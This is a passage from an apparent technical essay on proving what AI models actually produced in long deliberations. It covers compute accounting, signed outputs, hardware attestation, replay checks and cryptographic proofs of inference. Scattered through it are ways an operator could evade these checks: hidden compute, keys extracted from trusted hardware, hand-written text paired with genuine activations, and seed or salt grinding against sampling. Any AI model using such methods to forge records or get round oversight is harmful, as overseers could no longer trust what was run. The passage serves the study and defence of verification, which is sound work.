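Unreported runs use chips and electricity, which outsiders may be able to measure. In what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, a verifier estimates how much computation a data centre performed, works out how much of it the declared work explains, and asks about the rest. They had in mind international agreements under which one country checks that another isn't secretly training or running AI models on thousands of chips for months. An operator could use the same method to provide evidence that it ran few deliberations off the record.

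One way to do this starts from the number of hours during which the chips were active. The declared work accounts for

chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the software achieves. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion operations per token. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, so a billion tokens would take about 20 chip-hours at full speed. If the verifier assumes 10% utilization, it accepts 196 chip-hours as explained. An operator who secretly reaches 12.5% needs only 157, which leaves a fifth of the total, 39 chip-hours, for private runs. If the verifier instead assumes 12.5% and an honest operator manages 10%, a fifth of the operator's chip time will look suspicious. Utilization is hard to estimate because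 it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software.

The verifier can also estimate a chip's rate of computation by multiplying its power use by the operations it performs per unit of energy. That efficiency depends on the type of work, the clock speed and the temperature, and the same readings may fit several kinds of work, so an operator could declare whichever kind involves the fewest operations. A third approach compares the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce, but an operator might be able to imitate that pattern using fewer chip-hours.

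Other evidence can back up these measurements, though much of it isn't ready to use:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Chip time or energy that the declared work doesn't explain | Unsolved technical problems; needs sensors and probably separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
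| Security features inside the chips | A signed record of each job | Partly available; attackers have often broken such features |
| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Runs that employees know about | Usable soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Financial audits | Spending on chips or electricity that doesn't add up | Supplementary only, since people can forge documents |

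A year later, the AViD workshop's summary still described physical sensors as noisy and coarse, and many of the approaches discussed as not yet ready to deploy at scale.

Even accurate accounting can leave room for many unreported runs. Suppose a verifier can explain 98% of the activity of 10,000 GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI models. That would be impressive, since the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1–2% with the time of day alone. The unexplained 2% is equivalent to 200 GPUs, each of which could realistically produce 1,000 tokens a second. In March 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its own service had produced 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours on an average of about 1,800 GPUs, or nearly 1,100 a second per GPU. At 1,000 a second, 200 GPUs produce 17 billion tokens a day, nearly three times the output of the whole Fermat project. In the 11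 days that project took, they could complete 31 private runs of the same size. If each run had a 5% chance of reaching the conclusion an operator wanted, the operator would have an 80% chance of getting it at least once.

The unexplained share of activity matters less than the size of the cluster. At the same rate, seven GPUs could have produced the Fermat text in 11 days, although a larger model, or agents that reread long inputs, would need more GPUs. If an operator ran a deliberation on a sealed machine of that size and a verifier could explain 98% of its activity, the other 2% would be about 12 million tokens a day, too few for even one private run of similar length.

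The operator could still use other chips, because compute accounting covers only data centres that the verifier knows about. The chip time for 6 billion tokens costs about $3,300 at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, and sixty such private runs would cost about $200,000. They expect whistleblowers to help find hidden data centres and secret projects, because such efforts usually involve many people, but one employee with a cloud account could start the sixty runs alone.

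## Signed outputs and attested hardware

The methods described so far can show whether a text was changed after it was recorded, but not which model, if any, produced it, so they would not detect that an operator had written a deliberation by hand. The simplest evidence of origin is a signature from the company that ran the model.

### A signature from the model provider

Suppose the provider publishes a public key and signs each answer as it leaves the model:

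σ = Sign(H(w ‖ q ‖ r ‖ s))

Here w is the weight commitment, q the full input, r the answer and s the sampling settings. Anyone can check the signature σ years later without asking the provider. An operator who buys answers could no longer invent or alter one, or pass off a cheap model's answer as an expensive model's.

Anthropic has promised a prototype of something close to this, which would make outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights", as quoted in *AViD Workshop 2026*. Such a system would help developers detect tampering by staff or intruders. An auditor could also use it to tell whether the model in use is the one that outsiders evaluated.

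### Encrypted reasoning blocks

Commercial interfaces already return a field called a signature, but it has a different purpose. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, customers never receive the raw reasoning that many current models write before they answer. They get a summary written by another model or, by default on newer models, an empty field. The signature holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends the signature back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

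Outsiders can't verify the field. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined some blocks in May 2026 and concluded in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that they appear to contain no real digital signature. They look like authenticated encryption, which, like the secret-key codes on log entries, only a key holder can check.

At that time the blocks were not tied to one conversation or account. *Preserved thinking* describes checks Anthropic has since added to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning and training their own models on it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the servers check that the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages have not changed since the model produced the block. On four other recent models, they do so by default only for accounts opened since 31 August 2026. According to Anthropic, each block also records the one before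 it, so removing a block from the middle of a conversation invalidates the later ones, much as in a hash chain.

A reader could roughly test a published transcript by sending it back to Anthropic with its signed blocks. If somebody had changed an early prompt, the servers would return an error. But the check covers only what came before each block, so an operator could freely rewrite the last answer, which is usually the conclusion. A forged summary would also pass where the summary field came back empty, because the servers ignore any text added there. If Anthropic's servers have condensed the older part of a long conversation, the check starts from the condensed version.

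On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the test also fails for outsiders, because only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. The servers drop the block without an error when any other account submits it, so a court would need the operator's cooperation. Once Anthropic retires the models that can read the block, no one can run the test.

### Records that hold only a summary

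OpenAI's policy is similar. Customers can ask for a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, but the guide *Reasoning models* states that the raw tokens are not available. In a sample response in that guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so a customer who saved every visible token would have 14% of what the model wrote.

Customers are also losing access to other parts of the record. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since June 2026 OpenAI's coding tool has encrypted the instructions a main agent gives its subagents, most recently on the larger GPT-5.6 models. In a deliberation among dozens of agents, this would hide who asked whom to investigate what. Earendil, a company that builds agent software, complains in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) that during web searches the model reads source material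 the customer never receives.

Providers are unlikely to stop hiding their models' reasoning, because it is valuable to competitors. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users in one July 2026 campaign to extract it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from several companies' models that month, and the companies then blocked the methods the researchers had used. An operator who wants to publish everything can use a model with downloadable weights, though the strongest models aren't available this way. OpenAI's models of this kind give access to the raw reasoning, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

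A compromise is to log the encrypted blocks. Readers can't open them, but the provider could decrypt them for a court. In 2025 Anthropic told customers who "in rare cases" needed the full reasoning of its Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. The provider should also commit to its encryption key in advance, because with several common kinds of authenticated encryption, whoever chooses the keys can construct one encrypted block that decrypts to a different text under each of two keys.

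### When the signer is the suspect

A provider's signature is good evidence only if the provider is independent of the operator. A developer that publishes its own model's deliberations, as Anthropic did with the Fermat excerpts, is both provider and operator, so its signature would not be independent evidence.

A partial solution is to keep the signing key where the company can't use it at will. Some chips hold a key that signs only a description of the software the chip is running. The signed description is called an attestation, and the process has five steps.

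1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The machine measures its software as it starts. Each program is hashed into a running total before it runs: Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(codeᵢ)).
3. The reader sends a random number, called the challenge or nonce.
4. The chip signs the final measurement together with a short field that the software fills in, which includes the challenge.
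5. The reader checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, confirms that the challenge is the right one, and compares the measurement with a published value.

The toy hash shows why the second step works. Suppose the machine starts firmware called "fw" (29), then an operating system called "os" (34), then a model server called "llm" (37). The running total goes from 29 to 933 to 47, and 47 is the published measurement. If the operator swaps in a doctored operating system called "oz" (41), the total ends at 264. The doctored system can't remove its own measurement from the total, because the machine measured it before it ran and programs can only add to the total.

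The challenge prevents replays, in which an operator runs the approved software once, keeps the signed report and attaches it to any later text. With a published record, no reader is there to send a challenge when the model runs, so the operator can instead use a value that nobody could have predicted, together with the hash of the previous log entry, which fixes the report's place in the record.

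### Binding the text to the report

A measurement of the software doesn't identify the text that the software produced. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, a design for selling AI answers over a blockchain, put this into the field that the software fills in:

H(q) ‖ H(r) ‖ nonce

The field holds 64 bytes on Intel and AMD chips, and two SHA-256 hashes already fill it, so an implementation has to hash all three parts together. The formula also leaves out the weights. Chan and colleagues rely on the program's measurement to identify the model, but a program can load different weights without changing its own hash. A deliberation record needs something like

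d = H(w ‖ H(q) ‖ H(r) ‖ s ‖ hᵢ₋₁ ‖ nonce)

where hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. The protected software must compute w itself as it loads the weights, since otherwise the operator could supply the hash of one model and the weights of another. Hashing two terabytes takes one processor core about 17 minutes at two gigabytes a second. Several cores can split the work and combine their results in a Merkle tree.

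At start-up, the protected software can create a signing key that never leaves its memory and put the hash of the public key in a single chip report. It then signs each entry with that key, so 6 million entries don't need a new report each. A reader checks the report once and the signatures whenever needed.

When a model runs on GPUs, both the main processor and the GPUs need protection. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the computer's owner can't read it with ordinary software. The GPU's memory stays exposed unless the GPU has protections of its own. Nvidia's H100 can produce its own signed report. Software in the virtual machine checks that report, sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU, and only then sends it the weights and the prompt. The processor's report is the reader's evidence that the software made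 this check.

Large models are harder to run under this arrangement. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them, and the traffic between them also needs protection. Participants at the AViD workshop judged current systems generally unsuitable for running the largest models at scale.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Someone has to publish the measurement that readers compare against, and a dishonest publisher could approve a special build for one victim. Apple addressed this in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the measurement of every production build in a public append-only log and releases the software images so that researchers can inspect them. Before sending anything, the phone obtains the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements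 are in the log, much as Chrome refuses unlogged certificates. To run a build that copies prompts, Apple would have to log it where outsiders could find it.

Apple offered rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious kind of break-in and released tools for running the server software on a Mac. It said it photographs components at high resolution before sealing each server, fits a tamper switch, and rechecks the machines at the data centre while an outside observer watches.

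Apple's Private Cloud Compute still depends heavily on Apple, which designs the chips, writes the software, runs the public log of software builds and makes the phones that check the servers. An outside log and witnesses would reduce that dependence. Apple designed the system for privacy, not to produce evidence. A server deletes the request once it has answered, and the published design doesn't give users a signed answer they could show to a third party. An operator that wanted evidence could adopt a similar public log of builds, but would need to add signed entries and permanent storage.

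### Anthropic's design and attested agents

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), written with the security company Pattern Labs, describes a design that accounts for AI chips that don't yet fully support confidential computing. A small program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine and is the only software on the model servers that can decrypt weights and prompts. The rest of the server's software, which is much larger, can send the loader work but can't see inside its virtual machine. The loader runs only programs that an internal build server has signed after review by several engineers. A security chip measures the start-up, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurement is correct.

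Anthropic called this a sketch and published no speed figures. The design is meant to protect against intruders, not against Anthropic, which controls both the key server and the build server. Anthropic was exploring versions in which outside parties check the code and run their own key servers, which would suit a deliberation record better. It also suggested that the loader could require a safety classifier's signature before running the model. An operator could use the same mechanism to require a log receipt for each prompt, so that the model would run only on logged requests. This would support a claim of completeness only if nobody had an unencrypted copy of the weights, and a model's developer usually has one.

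*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation from models to agents. Its system, Omega, runs on AMD processors and H100 GPUs. Omega combines the hashes of an agent's code, its model and any adapters, its prompts and its tools into one attested identity. Software that the agent can't control checks each action against a policy and records it in a tamper-evident log, linked to the identity, the input and the context. A deliberation record needs nearly the same information. But Omega relies on each component behaving as its measurement implies once it has passed attestation.

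The delays from confidential virtual machines depend on how an operator divides agents among them. Bodea and colleagues found that each machine took about 18 seconds to start and that AMD's technology allows only about 500 of them on one computer. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, giving each agent its own machine led to a median wait of 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with ordinary containers. The slowest 1% waited at least 38 seconds, over 22 times as long as with containers. Omega avoids these delays by putting many agents in one machine, and its developers report that it matches the speed of unprotected systems. The delays would not matter for a few dozen agents that run for 11 days.

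The H100's protected mode also slows down the model itself. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu, Hang Yin and colleagues measured an overhead below 7% for most typical queries. It was close to zero for large models and long texts, because the overhead comes mainly from moving data between the processor and the GPU. Chan and colleagues assume about 15%, a figure from other work, and their own results are simulations. At 7%, the Fermat project would have needed about 18 more hours on the same hardware.

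### Operators who hold the machines

In the autumn of 2025, three papers showed that people with physical access can defeat these protections cheaply. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, broke security features of Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost about $50. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered a signing key from an Intel server with equipment costing under $1,000. TEE.fail, which also involved researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, compromised newer machines with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on a similar budget. The TEE.fail team used stolen keys to produce false reports that passed verification. They could also make AI work done on an unprotected machine appear to have been protected by an Nvidia GPU, because the GPU's protection relies on the processor's.

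Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and Anthropic leaves physical security to the companies that supply its computers. This is reasonable for the usual customer, who rents a server and worries about hackers or a curious administrator, because a large cloud company could lose many customers if its staff were caught opening servers.

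With a deliberation record, the attacker may be the operator itself, which could own the machines, control the building and have months to work undisturbed. With a single key extracted from the hardware, it can sign reports for text that no model produced, and readers can't distinguish them from genuine ones. Chip makers can revoke a stolen key, but only after they learn of the theft, and here the thief would be the key's apparent owner. Publishing log roots frequently doesn't help if the operator extracted the key before the deliberation began.

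Readers can limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting reports only from chips that the operator named in advance. Otherwise a key extracted from any compromised server in the world would be enough to forge a report. It helps more if an independent party houses the machines in sealed cabinets that record any attempt to open them. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which gives it some separation from the hardware, though both companies are major investors in Anthropic. A university or a national laboratory would have less at stake in the conclusion.

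### What a reader still has to trust

| What the reader trusts | How it could fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker | It certifies a key that is not locked inside a genuine chip, by mistake or under pressure from a government | Requiring reports from chips by two makers |
| The firmware | A flaw gives the machine's administrator a way around the protections | Rejecting reports that show an outdated version |
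| The published measurement | The approved software contains a way to insert or alter text | Public source code that anyone can compile to the same hash, and a log of builds |
| Physical custody | The owner extracts a key and forges reports | Independent hosting, seals and a list of accepted chips |

In February 2025 AMD disclosed a firmware flaw, found by Google researchers, that let an administrator load unauthorized low-level code into its processors and undermine SEV-SNP. AMD issued a fix, and the version numbers in an attestation report show whether the machine had installed it.

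The measurement can mislead even when the hardware works correctly. Some model software allows prefilling, in which the customer writes the first words of an answer and the model continues from there. A chip report on such software would be genuine, but the record might present the whole text as the model's view when the model wrote only the ending. Anthropic says Claude models from version 4.6 on reject prefilled answers. With other software, someone has to read the code behind the hash to check whether it allows prefilling, and confirm that the log marks who wrote which words.

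The AViD participants thought that when a government is the operator, reports generated inside its own data centre are not enough by themselves. They suggested combining the reports with readings from physical sensors, because the operator would find it harder to fake both.

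## Checking by recomputation

Attestation reports are weakest when the operator owns the machines that produce them. An outsider who has the model can avoid those machines by replaying the text, which means running the model again elsewhere and comparing the results. The checker needs the weights, the full input, the sampling settings and the seed, and proceeds as follows:

1. Hash the weights and compare the result with the weight commitment in the record.
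2. Rebuild the input by following the entry's parents back to the start.
3. Compute the model's scores at each position, and use the seed to work out which token the model should have written there.
4. Compare those tokens with the recorded ones.

Replaying text is faster than generating it because the checker already has the finished text and can feed it all through the model at once instead of one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check a model's output, reports that chips often process text three to five times faster this way. One pass can cover a whole conversation, because the model's scores at each position depend only on the text before it.

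### Why the same request can give different texts

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. A computer that keeps three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and still get 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8 and then 101. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work, and the small programs (kernels) that do the arithmetic.

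The order also depends on other customers' requests, because a server handles many requests together in a batch whose size changes with demand. In models that send each token through only some of their parts, the other requests in a batch can affect which parts process a given token.

These errors are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. The toy model writes "yes" if its random draw is below 0.73, or more exactly 0.73106. If the draw is 0.73105 and rounding lowers the threshold to 0.73104, the model writes "no". That "no" becomes part of the model's input for the next tokens, so the rest of the text can differ too.

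Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

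### Making the text repeatable

He and colleagues rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Thinking Machines has since reported a slowdown of about 5%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek calls its own minimal. Both companies use such kernels in training runs, and the slowdown may be larger for a commercial service with more varied requests.

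Those kernels give repeatable results only when the chip type and software are the same. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extends repeatability to different types of GPU with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. RepOps slowed large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work, by less than 30%, and slowed a small Llama model by about 60%.

If the software always gives the same output for the same input, a checker can require every token to match, and a single changed word will fail the check. Most records will come from services whose software doesn't do this, so researchers have designed checks that tolerate differences that arise without tampering.

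### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Many model servers choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

t = argmaxᵢ (zᵢ + T · gᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the seed fixes the random numbers gᵢ. Their distribution gives each token the same probability as the formula in the first section. Suppose the seed gives 0.2 to "yes" and 1.5 to "no". At T = 1, the toy model's totals are 2.2 and 2.5, so it should write "no". If the record has "yes", the checker notes a gap of 0.3. If the tokens match, the gap is zero.

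Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, caps the largest gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and rounding alone rarely produced a large gap. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish honest text from text generated by a model with weights compressed to four bits. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect.

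Much of Token-DiFR's ability to detect a substituted model comes from using the seed. A simpler test measures only how probable the text is under the stated model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average score matched the genuine model's, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

### Comparing activations

As a model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator save the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer after every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs the largest ones least. A polynomial encodes their values and positions in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. For the Fermat record, this would total 48 gigabytes, twice the size of its text.

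The checker recomputes the activations and compares them with the saved ones. Computers store each activation as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the finer digits. TOPLOC rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average where the exponents match.

When Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC across several types of GPU and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125. They report no errors in these tests, though they set the thresholds after looking at some of the same results. They also warn that compressing the model to eight bits is hard to distinguish from honest rounding. Karvonen and colleagues' variant, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a shared random projection. It detected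 four-bit compression of the model from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

### A check without the full model

Readers without a large computer can't run either of these checks. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) moves most of the work to a trusted platform. The platform trains a small network to do a simple task, such as listing which words occur in a prompt, using only the stated model's activations. The network should do badly on any other model's activations. The operator runs the first part of the network and returns about 4 kilobytes. The user runs the rest in under a hundredth of a second and checks the answer.

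In an early version, an attacker could compute 4 kilobytes of data without running any language model and pass the test 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore added a secret that the platform shares with the user.

They also showed that an answer's text alone is weak evidence of which model wrote it. They trained a classifier on 90,000 prompts to distinguish one model's answers from those of six smaller models. It rejected 36% of that model's answers and accepted 59% of the smaller models' answers.

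| | Token-DiFR | TOPLOC | SVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | Weights, input, text, settings and seed | Weights, input, text and saved activations | Prompt, the operator's 4 kilobytes, part of a small network and a secret |
| Cheating tried | Compressed weights or working memory, wrong temperature, wrong seed, random errors in 1% of tokens | Different models, hidden instructions, different number formats | Six smaller models, forged responses |
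| Honest text rejected | Threshold allows at most 1% | None | 3.49% of prompts on average |
| Cheating missed | Almost none with enough tokens, except the smallest changes on one model when the honest runs came from several types of GPU | None | Under 3% of prompts when a smaller model answered |

SVIP's errors matter less over many prompts. If both error rates are below 5%, testing 30 independent prompts reduces the chance of a wrong overall verdict to less than 1 in 100,000. But this assumes that an operator who cheats does so on all 30.

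### Genuine activations for an invented text

These methods are mainly designed to catch a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model. The operator of a deliberation may be willing to pay for the right model but want to change the text it produced. The operator can write an argument by hand, run the stated model over it once and save the activations. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR would both accept the result, because the activations are genuine. SVIP's test covers only the prompt, so the operator could pair the prompt with any answer.

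Token-DiFR checks whether the model would have chosen the recorded words. Text generated with the wrong seed was detectable after 100 to 500 tokens, and a long handwritten passage should be at least as easy to detect. A change to a few words is harder to detect. If 2% of tokens differ in an honest replay, the Fermat record would have 120 million mismatches, and a checker couldn't treat each one as fraud.

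An operator could exploit this by changing only tokens where the choice was close. An entry of 1,000 tokens might have 20 places where rounding could have changed the choice. The operator could take the other token at one of them, let the model continue from there, and try another place if it disliked the ending. Each version would probably pass the check. Repeatable software prevents this, but an operator who can choose the seed could still try different seeds until it liked the ending.

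### Two servers and a referee

Replay is little use to a court or a journalist without the hardware to rerun the model. Refereed delegation lets someone with a modest computer settle a disagreement between two parties that each ran the whole model. Ran Canetti and colleagues described the approach for ordinary programs in 2013, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to machine learning in Verde.

Suppose the operator and a university run the same deliberation with the same weights, inputs and seeds, and get different texts. The referee finds out who is wrong in four steps:

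1. Each party divides its run into 100 stretches and sends a hash of its state at the end of each.
2. The referee finds the first stretch where the hashes differ. The parties agreed at its start and disagreed at its end.
3. The parties rerun that stretch, divide it into 100 smaller ones and repeat the process until they reach a single step, such as writing one token.
4. Each party sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs, and computes it.

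At least one party must have got that operation wrong, and the referee can now tell which. Canetti and colleagues used bisection, halving the disputed stretch each round, which would take 33 rounds for 6 billion tokens. With 100 hashes per round, it takes five rounds, and the parties rerun only about 1% of their work. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

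The referee reaches the right result only if at least one party is honest. If both submit false texts, the referee will accept one of them or, if the texts are identical, have no dispute to settle. The second party should therefore be someone who would gain from exposing the operator, such as a critic of its conclusion. Both parties also need repeatable software, or the referee could blame an honest party for a rounding difference.

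Having a second party run everything at least doubles the computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that the total, including the slowdown from RepOps, is less than ten times the computation of a single run, compared with at least 10,000 times for full cryptographic proofs.

### Opening random paths

If nobody else can run the model, the operator can commit to its own computation and let a checker inspect random parts of it. In the method of Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the operator puts all the activations in a Merkle tree and sends the root. The checker then sends a random number that selects a path through the model, starting from one value in the output. For each value aⱼ on the path, the operator reveals the activations and weights that produced it, with inclusion proofs, and the checker tests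 whether

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects activation aᵢ to aⱼ, and φ is a fixed function. The path then continues from a randomly chosen aᵢ until it reaches the input. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single random values, but this could miss a difference between two models that is noticeable only in their later layers. A full path includes those layers and ends at an input that the operator can't change.

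For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the operator took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, and the checker took 12.44 milliseconds to verify a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. On the same computer, the cryptographic proof system zkLLM took 388 seconds to create a proof and 2.36 seconds to verify it.

The faster method gives a weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues tested whether it detects an operator that runs a different model, and it distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version on every path they tried. They also tried to forge activations for the chat version, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. But they leave open whether the method can stop an operator that invents an answer and arranges the activations to fit.

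One proven limit is that if the operator falsifies one value in a layer of N, a random path has a 1/N chance of hitting it. In a layer of 4,096 values, the checker would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding the false value. At 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs would total 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) commits to activations with polynomials instead of hashes. On LLaMA2, committing added 0.97% to the model's running time, and checking without a GPU added another 0.12%. The checker concentrates on the layers that seem to matter most to the output. Its chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which values it asks for, and a valid commitment doesn't show that the values came from the model. A trusted party must also set up the system and keep a secret from the operator.

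A similar system, CommitLLM, comes from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems in Argentina. The center reports that CommitLLM slows the operator by 12% to 14%, and that a routine check of a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor. At that speed, checking a random 1% of the Fermat tokens would take about 22 hours.

### How many checks are enough

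A checker can also sample whole entries and replay only those. If a fraction f of the entries is bad and the checker picks k entries at random, the chance of finding at least one bad entry is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of a record's entries are bad, replaying 300 random entries has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of replays needed hardly depends on the record's size, so a checker of the Fermat record could replay 300 of its 6 million entries, or about 300,000 output tokens.

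| Bad entries among 6 million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 600,000 | 29 |
| 60,000 | 299 |
| 6,000 | About 3,000 |
| 600 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 5.7 million |

The operator must commit to the record before anyone draws the sample. If it knew the 300 entries in advance, it could generate those honestly and invent the rest. The safest order is to send the root to witnesses, then select the entries with a number from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes unpredictable values at set times.

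Using the root to choose the sample is riskier, because the operator can keep changing a salt until the root selects only good entries, much as it could evade a sampling rule based on a record's hash. If 1% of a record's entries are bad, 300 checks miss all of them about 5% of the time, so the operator would need about 20 attempts on average, each taking about two dozen hashes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for sampled cryptographic proofs, accounts for 2⁶⁴ such attempts by using more samples.

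Sampling is nearly useless against a single decisive change. Suppose that on the second day an agent concludes that an objection succeeds, and the operator changes "succeeds" to "fails" before letting the run continue. Every later entry is a genuine response to the altered text, so it will pass replay. Only one entry in 6 million would fail, so 300 random checks have a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding it.

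A checker can improve the odds by starting from the final verdict and replaying every entry it relied on. Replaying everything may be better for an important deliberation, since that should take less computing time than producing the text did.

### Keeping the model available

All the replay methods require someone other than the operator to have the weights. Song points out that customers of a closed model lack the weights, the seed and the full input, which may include a hidden system prompt. A developer could let a few auditors replay entries on its premises, but unless they brought their own machines, they would still have to trust the developer's hardware. Cryptographic proofs can avoid this problem because they let others check entries without seeing the weights.

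The weight commitment must be as old as the record. Otherwise, an operator could invent a transcript, train a model until it reproduces the text, and present that model years later as the original.

Someone also has to keep the weights for as long as readers might want a replay. Storing them is cheap, since even the largest models fit on a few disks. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but a record may outlast the company, and the promise doesn't give outsiders access to the weights.

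The software is harder to preserve. The checker needs the program that splits text into tokens, the code that assembles the inputs, the sampling code and the kernels, and each may depend on a particular version of the others. Kernels written for one chip may not run on its successors, or may round differently on them. An exact replay in 30 years would require working chips of the original type, or software that reproduces their rounding on newer chips.

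## Cryptographic proofs of inference

Replaying a text requires the model's weights and suitable chips. With a cryptographic proof of inference, the operator generates a proof once and attaches it to the record. Anyone can then check the entry on an ordinary processor, even decades later, without having the model. Current systems use roughly 40 to 95 times as much GPU time to generate a proof as to run the model over the same text.

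### The claim to prove

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for language models, states the claim as an equation:

y = F(W, x, r), where C_W is a commitment to W

The prompt x, seed r, output y and weight commitment C_W are public, but the weights W can stay secret. F is the complete procedure that generates text from weights, a prompt and a seed. A valid proof means that, except with negligible probability, the prover holds weights that match C_W and produce exactly y from x and r. To use weights other than W, the operator would have to find a hash collision.

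The toy model has the weights 2 and 1, and its seed gives a first draw of 0.80, so F returns "no". If the operator publishes "yes", the equation is false, and following the proof procedure honestly cannot produce a proof of it. The same is true if the operator publishes a handwritten argument. That argument would pass the activation checks described earlier if the operator had run it through the right model, but here every token must be the one that F returns.

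The operator must not be able to pick a convenient seed. In Solberg's system, the seed r is a hash of the weight commitment, the prompt, the settings and a random number supplied by the client. The operator of a deliberation may also be the client, so the random number has to come from another source, which the next section covers.

### Replacing the model with whole numbers

Proof systems work with integers, and ordinary model software rounds differently from one run to the next. Designers therefore replace the model with an integer version in which every rounding has one correct result. Solberg's version stores activations as 24-bit integers, scales them down to between −127 and 127 before each matrix product, and replaces functions such as the exponential with lookup tables.

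In the toy model, a table replaces the softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The table lists rounded values of 1,024 × exp(−d), where d is how far a token's score is below the highest score.

| Distance below the top score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table entry | 1,024 | 377 | 139 | 51 |

"Yes" has the top score and gets 1,024. "No" is one point lower and gets 377, for a total of 1,401. Multiplying the draw of 0.80 by 1,401 and rounding down gives 1,120. Numbers below 1,024 belong to "yes" and the rest to "no", so the model writes "no". Every computer that follows these rules gets the same answer.

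Once the reply is complete, the operator runs the integer model over the prompt and reply in a single pass, as in a replay. The operator commits to the intermediate values, then proves that each one follows from the others.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

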